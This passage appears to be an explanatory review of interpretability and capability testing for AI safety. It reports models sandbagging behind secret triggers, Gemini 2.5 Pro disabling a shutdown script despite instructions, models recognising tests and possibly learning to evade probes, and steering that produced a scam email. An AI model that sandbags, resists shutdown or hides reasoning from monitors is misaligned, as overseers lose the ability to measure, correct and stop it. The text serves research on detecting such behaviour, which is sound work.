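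The features included ones for backdoors in code, treacherous behaviour, scam emails and biological weapons development. Some clearly influenced what the model did. When the researchers artificially strengthened the scam feature, Sonnet wrote a scam email that its safety training would normally have stopped. The email, which anyone could read, was good evidence of a capability, but that evidence didn't come from the feature's label.

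Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer too much from the existence of such features. They distinguished knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. In one of their examples, a user asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, and a feature for harmful subjects contributed more than any other to the word "cannot" in its refusal. So a reviewer who deleted every feature with an alarming label might have removed part of the model's protection against misuse.

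The team couldn't inspect all the features, so it mostly searched by giving the model text on a chosen subject and seeing which features became active. This works for dangers that researchers can already name, but the 2022 plan was also meant to find dangers they couldn't name. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of a full list of features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training Claude.

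### Whether two searches find the same features

If an autoencoder finds the features a model uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. They concluded that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up activations but not an "exhaustive and universal list" of what the model uses.

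In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to see which features fail to reappear. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% and the 30% come from different models and matching rules, so comparing them doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

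The unstable features were active less often, and many responded only to superficial things such as word fragments. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each autoencoder, so the autoencoders seem to have divided that region into features in different ways.

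This is reassuring for researchers who want the main features of a model, but less so for anyone trying to show that a dangerous ability is absent. An ability that matters once in a million conversations would also have little effect on average predictions. And if several sets of features describe the same region equally well, a reviewer has no obvious reason to check one rather than another.

Low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder's features have stabilized. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens of activations. With 25 or 50 million tokens, the reconstructions usually preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million. The features needed much more data to stabilize. In one set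 of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features after 5 million tokens closely matched those of the 500-million-token version, rising to 29% after 50 million.

An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well while its list of features is still changing. More data helps, but Ghosh and colleagues' theory only guarantees that the lists will converge if all the best solutions contain the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that this condition often fails.

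Agreement between autoencoders would not prove that the labels were right either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders produced features with plausible explanations even for language models that had random weights and had learned nothing.

### Testing by prompting and further training

Capability tests avoid these problems because they don't require a list of what is inside the model. Testers give the model tasks and try to get its best performance, a process called elicitation. They can reword the instructions, add worked examples, provide tools or train the model further on correct answers. If the model then succeeds, it has the capability, or can at least acquire it with that much help.

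A model's failure on a test for a dangerous capability is harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or it may be concealing what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging could lead developers to release a model with too few safeguards. It need not involve scheming. For example, a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might leave a model that performs badly on tests but still has the knowledge.

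In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators could recognise such models. One team built five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the input contained a secret signal. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained the five models.

Cedar, one of the two, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One question was how many musical instruments someone had, given a list that included five trombones. Cedar correctly answered 11 when it was given the signal, but 8 when it wasn't. It miscounted in much the same style as the small model, which answered 6, and nothing in Cedar's answer showed that the mistake was deliberate.

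The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its signal to underperform was the indentation in the description of its tools. The builders also gave some models harmless habits that might look suspicious.

In the first phase, the evaluators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for the others.

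| Model | What it was | Evaluators' estimate in phase one | Estimate in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | The small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

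The evaluators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should release. The thresholds for winning probably encouraged them to give extreme estimates, but most of their errors were large.

Prompting misled them most. They tried prompts ranging from worked examples to Bible verses, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than an honest model. But honest models often improved as much as Cedar did, sometimes in response to unrelated text.

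The white-box results were better but hard to use. Probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements gave Cedar high scores across many tasks. They also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and couldn't distinguish Oak's sandbagging from its normal performance. The evaluators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on their scores, which were the best evidence they had against Cedar.

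Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Both sandbagging models had active features for concepts such as programming errors and hedging, which might have raised suspicion. But in the original Llama 3.3 70B, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the same tests was one for refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. The researchers disagreed about how much the autoencoders would have helped.

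Further training was much more effective at restoring the hidden abilities. Training on one correct demonstration of a task, repeated many times, raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with its secret signal. The evaluators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Oak's secret signal raised its score by only 13 points, so we can't conclude that it had been hiding 35 points' worth of ability. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the evaluators suspicious of it. On noughts and crosses, most models approached a perfect score after one demonstration because they could copy the winning moves against an opponent that always played the same way.

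These false positives matter less if developers only want to know how dangerous a model could be. They can use the score after training as their estimate, whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging or poor prompting. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training the model on the task being tested to remove any sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether there was any. Developers would still want to detect sandbagging, because a model that hides its abilities may be hiding other things.

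The recommendation works only if developers have a correct demonstration of the right task. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. For open-ended work such as original research, nobody may be able to provide a correct demonstration, and for a capability that nobody has named, there is no task to demonstrate. The method may also be less effective against a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals, because such a model could perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and continue to underperform elsewhere. The study can't provide a general detection rate because it used only ten test models, counting an easier trial game, and one team of evaluators.

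### Removing a capability during training

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous information. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the text used to train models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities.

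Filtering affects every user, including a biosecurity laboratory with a good reason to ask about viruses. A developer could train separate models on differently filtered data, but that would be extremely expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that aims for the same result from a single training run.

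For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer. When the model trains on text about virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. Training updates the module more often than the general weights, and sometimes doesn't update the general weights at all, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. A developer can later delete the module for ordinary users and keep it for a laboratory. With four modules, the developer can make 16 versions of the model by keeping or deleting each one.

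The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module reduced the model's performance on that subject nearly to the level of a model trained without the data, while general performance stayed close to normal. The deleted knowledge was also hard to restore by training the model on malicious data. When the researchers instead used an existing method for removing knowledge from a finished model, similar training restored most of the knowledge. That method had apparently suppressed the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who used it might accidentally create a sandbagging model.

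In the main experiments, GRAM worked about as well as taking a model trained on filtered data and adding specialised knowledge afterwards through small detachable sets of weights. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when half of the training data had no labels. With half the labels missing, it also beat ordinary filtering, because the virology module could still learn from unlabelled virology text.

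GRAM is a white-box method, but researchers can use it without explaining how a module works or labeling its features. They can check the result against a model that was never trained on the data. There is no comparable standard for checking a feature list, because nobody knows what a language model's true list would contain.

The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion weights, and Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text about each subject, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Developers must also choose the subjects before training, so a capability that nobody has named gets no module. *Position* lists compositional generalization, in which a model combines things it learned separately, as an open problem for capability control. A model without its virology module still has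 general knowledge of biology and chemistry, and Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with such knowledge for any method to separate them.

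## Whether the newer goals require mechanistic methods

Developers can delete GRAM's virology module and measure the effect without knowing how the module works. In many of the most useful results so far, researchers likewise read or changed something inside a model without being able to explain how the model produced the behaviour. People who say that safety requires interpretability may mean such white-box methods or may mean mechanistic explanations.

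### Three meanings of "require"

To say that a goal requires mechanistic methods could mean any of the following:

- **Necessity:** no other method could achieve the goal, even in principle.
- **Superiority:** other methods could achieve it, but mechanistic ones are the best available.
- **Added evidence:** mechanistic methods find things that other methods miss.

People can make the same three claims about white-box methods that don't explain a model's mechanisms, and evidence for these methods may not support mechanistic ones, or vice versa. Anthropic used a white-box method to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, which added evidence that the original tests had not provided. The method didn't require knowing how that recognition affected the model's choices, so the case provides little evidence about mechanistic explanation.

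It is hard to show that mechanistic methods are necessary for verifying claims about a model's behaviour. A language model has a finite number of possible inputs because its input length is limited, so someone with unlimited time could test them all. Calling mechanistic methods necessary is therefore useful only if it means that no feasible amount of testing would be enough. Claims about what a model computes internally are different, because even a complete list of its outputs might not settle them.

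The table gives the least demanding kind of method that could meet each goal.

| Goal | Least demanding method | When the goal demands more |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Black-box | The model may behave differently when tested |
| Clues about causes | Black-box | The pattern is too complicated to find by varying inputs |
| Transfer to new settings | Black-box | Nobody suspects the shortcut that will fail |
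| Useful information | Black-box | The model uses a concept that people lack |
| Fair decisions | Black-box | Someone asks whether the model estimates race internally |
| Finding a hidden objective | Black-box | The model conceals it well |
| Ruling out a hidden objective | None at present | |
| A claim about every input | Black-box, if software restricts the outputs | The model can answer freely |
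| Testing for a named capability | Black-box | The model fails, perhaps on purpose |
| Listing unnamed capabilities | None at present | |

### The older goals

A hospital can decide whether to trust a model by comparing the model's mistakes with a doctor's. It needs more evidence only if the model might behave differently outside the tests, in which case the question becomes whether the model has hidden objectives.

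A scientist looking for causes can change one input at a time and see which changes affect a model's prediction. The result is a hypothesis about the world, which the scientist would still have to test by experiment even with a mechanistic explanation of the model. But Amodei points out that AI systems find patterns in DNA and protein data that people often can't understand, and varying the inputs may not be enough to extract such a pattern.

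White-box methods have helped chess grandmasters learn from a model. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about research led by Lisa Schut and Been Kim on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. The researchers extracted a concept from the program's internals and taught it to grandmasters using chess problems the grandmasters had been unable to solve. Nanda knew of no other case in which people had learned a superhuman concept this way. A post-hoc explanation is usually enough, as when an adviser gives a student reasons for choosing a conference.

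The pneumonia case is some evidence that the older goals could require people to look inside a model, since researchers found the asthma rule by reading a program whose rules were its whole mechanism. Still, they could have confirmed the danger in the neural networks with a black-box test, by adding a history of asthma to a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Reading the rules let researchers find the problem without first suspecting asthma. But each record contained so few facts that they could also have tested every one, though they might have missed harmful combinations.

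Fairness is more awkward still, because whether a model relies on a proxy for race can be a question about its internals. Suppose a lender's model receives two facts about each applicant, *a* and *b*, whose sum closely tracks race. Here are two ways it might calculate a score from a starting value *c*:

- Model A: score = *c* − *a* − *b*
- Model B: *r* = *a* + *b*, then score = *c* − *r*

Model B calculates what amounts to an estimate of race and then uses it. Model A never calculates one, but both models give every applicant the same score, so no black-box test can tell them apart. A probe wouldn't help either, because it could add *a* and *b* itself and would detect race in both models. To distinguish them, an investigator has to know which quantities each model calculates and how it uses them. A mechanistic explanation is therefore strictly necessary for an old goal when the goal is stated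 this way.

However, few people need to know the answer. The two models treat any given applicant the same way, so a regulator who cares about their effects can compare scores across groups. An applicant who wants to know whether *a* mattered can ask someone to rerun the model with a different value of *a*. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica could have used the same kind of test to check directly whether race changed the score, if it had been able to run COMPAS on invented defendants who differed only in race.

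### The newer goals

Black-box methods can find a hidden objective if it affects what the model writes, and in AuditBench they beat the white-box tools. But neither kind worked well on the models that concealed their behaviour best, so the results don't establish that either kind is necessary or superior for finding well-concealed objectives.

To rule out a hidden objective, developers would need evidence about situations they haven't tested and perhaps can't imagine. A complete and correct mechanistic explanation might provide that evidence, but no one has such an explanation for a large language model. Even if it were sufficient, it might not be necessary. ARC, for example, hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe from explanations that no person could understand.

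Proving a claim about every input requires no interpretability if software limits the model to approved answers. For a model that can answer freely, developers would need a proof based on its weights. Understanding the mechanism shortened such proofs for tiny transformers. Checking every input also worked but took far more computation, so mechanistic methods are better for those models.

Testers can often show that a model has a specific capability by asking it to do the task, or by training it on correct demonstrations if it fails. This training is a white-box method because it changes the weights, but testers don't have to read the weights or explain the result. The concern that models could help make biological weapons is new, but testing for that ability can be less demanding than testing whether a loan model estimates applicants' race.

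Unnamed capabilities are harder to test for because nobody knows which task to set. The pneumonia researchers faced the same difficulty with patterns they didn't suspect, but they had a model simple enough to read. How demanding a goal is therefore depends less on how new it is than on whether investigators know what to look for and whether they need to find one example or show that none exist.

### The argument for mechanistic explanation

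Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, offer a philosophical case for mechanism. They argue that existing explanation methods work well for particular decisions but don't reveal how a system works as a whole. Their argument, together with later ones, suggests four premises:

1. Developers need to know how a model will act in situations they can't test.
2. Good behaviour in tests is evidence about those situations only if whatever produced it will still operate there.
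3. To know whether it will, developers must understand what produces the behaviour. Detecting a signal that accompanies it is not enough.
4. Developers can gain enough of this understanding to rely on it.

Few people dispute that developers can't test everything. Kästner and Crook treat mechanistic work as a necessary complement to testing.

One argument for the need for understanding comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this mistake. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels.

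Once someone has thought of the label trick, though, a black-box test can measure how often it works. Knowing the mechanism was most useful for predicting which other tricks would work. That is good evidence that mechanistic methods add something, but developers might still have found the weakness without them.

Only the third premise separates mechanistic explanation from white-box reading. A probe that detects deception in a thousand test cases may fail in a new situation, just as a model that behaved well in testing may behave badly. Developers who knew why the deception signal appears would have better grounds for expecting it to appear again. But people rely on things they don't fully understand after testing them in many different conditions. A probe that kept working on unfamiliar models, languages and tasks would deserve some confidence even if nobody could explain why it worked.

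The last premise is the most disputed. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that the plan assumes someone who understood a network's algorithms in enough detail could recognise strategic deception among them. Investigators might understand every calculation and still disagree about whether those calculations amount to an intention to deceive.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic position

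In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers don't need near-complete understanding of models to make AI safer. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, both its own and others'. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, which involved large models, long written reasoning and many actions in complex environments.

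The team gave several reasons for the slow progress. Features overlap inside a model, and sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with substantial error. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which makes it harder to tell what the disabled component did. Choosing words partly at random and using outside tools also make a model's overall process much more complicated than a single pass through its layers.

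The DeepMind team's main example of success was the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Anthropic's researchers understood little of the model's internals, but they exposed a serious problem with its tests. Their best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research on them. The DeepMind team noted that people with experience of mechanistic interpretability were well suited to this project, even though it wasn't mechanistic interpretability.

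The team therefore recommends trying simple methods first, including black-box ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates this with an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them all, and that it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

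Gemini's behavior looked like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by instructions both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. They then changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini always complied. They did not go on to use resource-intensive white-box tools.

The experiment is strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused the resistance in that environment. It is weaker evidence that Gemini would never resist shutdown elsewhere, because a model with a hidden goal of surviving could also have complied when the prompt became stricter. The simple methods worked for the researchers' purpose, which was to explain one behaviour.

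The team also wants researchers to judge their work by tasks with measurable results. Researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as models acting differently when tested, and choose a "proxy task" on a current model that would indicate progress on that problem. For example, they might suppress a model's test-aware behaviour while checking that the change isn't just a side effect of the intervention. Those who start with open exploration should stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that would confirm what they think they have learned.

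This recommendation came partly from the team's own experience. In 2024 it had judged sparse autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how few features they used to do so. It later found these measures hard to interpret, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. The team says it learned much more from practical comparisons, such as the one where a simple probe was better at recognising harmful requests.

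A proxy task can test understanding too. Researchers might try to find a planted aim, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. If they think a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, they can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful requests. But a method can do well on a task for the wrong reasons. The team warns that a lie detector might miss strategic deception and still score highly by catching models that write "I should lie now".

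The DeepMind team wants some ambitious work to continue. It considers full reverse engineering one bet among several, and would welcome a complicated method that did better on a task that matters. The team therefore rejects the claim that useful safety work requires mechanistic explanation, but allows that such explanation might add evidence or turn out to be superior.

The team's standard is less suited to showing that something is absent. Finding planted aims, however many, doesn't show that a method would find every other aim. So the team prefers to gather evidence about particular incidents rather than try to prove that a model is aligned. It therefore disagrees with ambitious researchers about which goals are realistic as well as which methods to use.

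Some critics think this gives up too much. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to getting better results on a chosen measure. One reader of the DeepMind article replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding results within ten years might steer people away from such discoveries. Another reader thought most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but believes too many researchers already prefer it.

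According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey's group at Anthropic takes a position in between. Out of curiosity, the group investigates a strange behaviour until it has an explanation, and it finds tasks more useful for checking the explanation at the end than for directing the research.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once hoped to understand everything important in a model. In September 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this ambition had not worked out very well, though using a model's internals had already produced real benefits. Nanda no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive, and didn't expect any other method to either. Nanda compared such a guarantee to a promise that a particular person will never betray you.

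Earlier that year, Nanda had criticised the common argument that people must examine a deceptive AI's thoughts because it can easily fake its words but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda replied that this holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Researchers can misread features or miss them altogether, and a capable model might learn to arrange its calculations so that their tools don't work. Even if it didn't, it may contain many odd rules for special cases, so it is unclear whether understanding even 99% of the model would be enough to conclude that none of the rest was deceptive.

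Nanda's alternative is to combine several imperfect methods. Suppose that tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a probe misses 50%. If their misses are independent, developers who use both will miss

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

or 10%. The probe halves the number of missed models, although it is much less reliable than the tests. If the probe always fails on the models that pass the tests, however, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

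This argument supports adding any white-box method whose mistakes differ from those of black-box tests. Probes are especially attractive because they take so little compute that a developer could run them on every conversation and send suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate monitor. In the DeepMind experiment on harmful requests, jailbreaks got models to help, but the models' activations still indicated that the requests were harmful. Nanda cautions that few people have yet tried to fool such probes, so their performance against determined attackers is uncertain.

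Nanda is less confident about the distant future, when many AIs might study models much faster than people can. The argument is a forecast about human research, and better methods could prove it wrong.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, criticizes mechanistic interpretability more broadly. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study without following every molecule or neuron. They see no reason to assume that a model reasons in steps a person could understand.

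They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave out unusual cases, and that the danger often lies in those cases. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model at least a billion times. If this were possible without losing anything important, developers could presumably have built a far simpler model in the first place.

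Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They note that some methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave almost the same answer after researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. In 2021, other researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. A 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla took months to find components involved in one task, and those components explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly.

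The argument from size is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explanations of single behaviours. The preeclampsia diagram described one answer without compressing everything Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned. But such a diagram can't support a claim about every input, because that claim must also cover unusual cases. A longer explanation that computers could check might avoid the limits of human memory, but only if such an explanation exists and someone can find it.

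The argument from results has held up less well. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came from interpretability, such as a better image classifier in 2013, but these mostly improved performance and don't directly answer a complaint about safety. The later audits are a better reply. Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations to trace its unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. But this success came mainly from white-box reading, so it doesn't show that Hendrycks and Hiscott were wrong about mechanism.

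Hendrycks and Hiscott are optimistic about some white-box methods and recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change a model's behaviour. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks. They observe that Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan suits this approach better than his own, since a scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

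### The defence of ambitious reverse engineering

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered the pragmatists in December 2025 with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they may mislead. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program directly, can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would do the same when competing explanations predict similar behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

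Gao's other reason is that future AI may differ greatly from present models. Developers have a better chance of predicting when a safety method will stop working if they know why it works. Knowing only that it works is like having fixed a program by changing settings until the error disappeared.

Gao also argues that ambitious research has produced measurable results. To test an explanation of a behaviour, researchers can replace the activity of every component outside the explanation with its average value and check whether the behaviour persists. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. By late 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

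But Gao's team trained new models designed to be easier to understand, so the comparison with the earlier work isn't exact. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. A realistic next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. The work is a reasonable argument for continuing the research, but it gives a developer little help in deciding whether to release a model now.

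One reader questioned what full understanding of a large model would mean, since no person could remember every detail. Someone might look up the details needed for each question, but to be certain of an answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturned it. The reader asked how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if ambitious researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain.

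Another reader argued that the difference matters because training a model against a detector also encourages the model to evade it. If developers understood the cause of a problem, they could correct that cause and might depend less on a signal that the model can learn to hide. This is a good reason to want mechanistic explanations, though nobody has yet shown that they withstand this training pressure in large models.

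*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Somani, 2026) offers a more limited defence. It proposes that researchers aim to debug models by finding the mechanism responsible for a failure, changing it without harming other behaviour, and then using formal methods to prove that the repair works on every input in a restricted set. For example, they might prove that part of a model can't bypass a safety check unless a particular feature is active.

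Somani rejects the idea of proving that a large model will never produce harmful output. Software engineers can't prove that the Chrome browser will never crash, but they can prove that certain routines handle memory safely. This version of the mechanistic programme would support worst-case claims about narrow uses of a model. It would not rule out a hidden aim that appears outside those uses, so even Somani, who defends mechanistic methods, doesn't promise the guarantee that the most demanding safety goals require.

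### When models write down less of their reasoning

The pragmatic case depends partly on black-box evidence remaining useful, and there are signs that it is becoming less so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for catching problems than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

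These findings make it riskier to rely on written reasoning, because a model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning might also be able to plan misconduct that way. They don't show that either model does so. The result for Mythos 5.2 concerns only what it can do without writing, so its developers would need other evidence to learn whether it tends to hide anything.

Written reasoning is only one kind of black-box evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems. The researchers first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. They found the four incidents they already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.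 An earlier search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access.

That search could work without clear reasoning from the model, because an attack on a real system leaves traces in the model's actions. A hidden aim that hasn't yet led to any action leaves no such traces. In the Gemini case, the model's written reasoning suggested the right explanation, and the researchers then tested it by changing the prompt. They could have run the same test without useful reasoning from Gemini, but they might have taken much longer to think of it.

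This decline may support only white-box reading, rather than mechanistic explanation. Lindsey uses it to argue for monitoring activations directly. If a probe detected an unwritten thought about cheating, developers could stop the model without knowing how the thought arose or how it would have affected the next action.

Mechanistic work could still help developers decide whether to trust a probe's warnings. They can now compare the warnings with what the model writes, but this check becomes less useful as the writing becomes less informative. They could instead test the probe on planted behaviours. They could also trace whether the signal it detects influences the model's choices, which would provide part of a mechanistic explanation. The decline in readable reasoning therefore gives developers a strong reason to use white-box methods and some reason to seek partial explanations, but it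 doesn't establish that they need a complete account of the model.

### The evidence in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what a developer relies on in practice when making a case for its own models. It argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers, including Mythos 5, and supports this conclusion with four narrower claims.

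| Source of evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment on this evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Track record |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely | Experiments on training |
| The processes used to train these models | Somewhat unlikely | Knowledge of how developers made the models |
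| The alignment assessment | Unlikely | Examination of the models themselves |

Only the alignment assessment examines the finished models directly. The other evidence concerns how developers made those models or what happened with other models, so it isn't clearly black-box or white-box. The assessment can include white-box findings, as it did in the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But none of the four claims is that Anthropic understands the mechanism by which a model chooses its actions.

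Anthropic combines these moderately strong claims into a stronger one, which is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. But they may be less independent than they look. If earlier models also recognised their tests and hid their aims, both the track record and the new assessment would be too reassuring. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A white-box measure of that awareness could therefore strengthen both parts of the case.

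Much of the argument would also hold if a model turned out to be misaligned. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that several kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated. Its safeguards include monitoring the models' work, reviewing code changes, protecting model weights and restricting computing environments. A restricted environment can limit the damage a model does even if its objectives are unknown.

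METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this part of the case in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

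Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore check whether Anthropic's written evidence supported its conclusions, but they did not take their own measurements of the models' activations for the review. This limitation matters more as developers rely more on white-box evidence. Outsiders can repeat many black-box tests through an ordinary interface, but they can check a claim about activations only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. METR expects its future reviews to have different terms.
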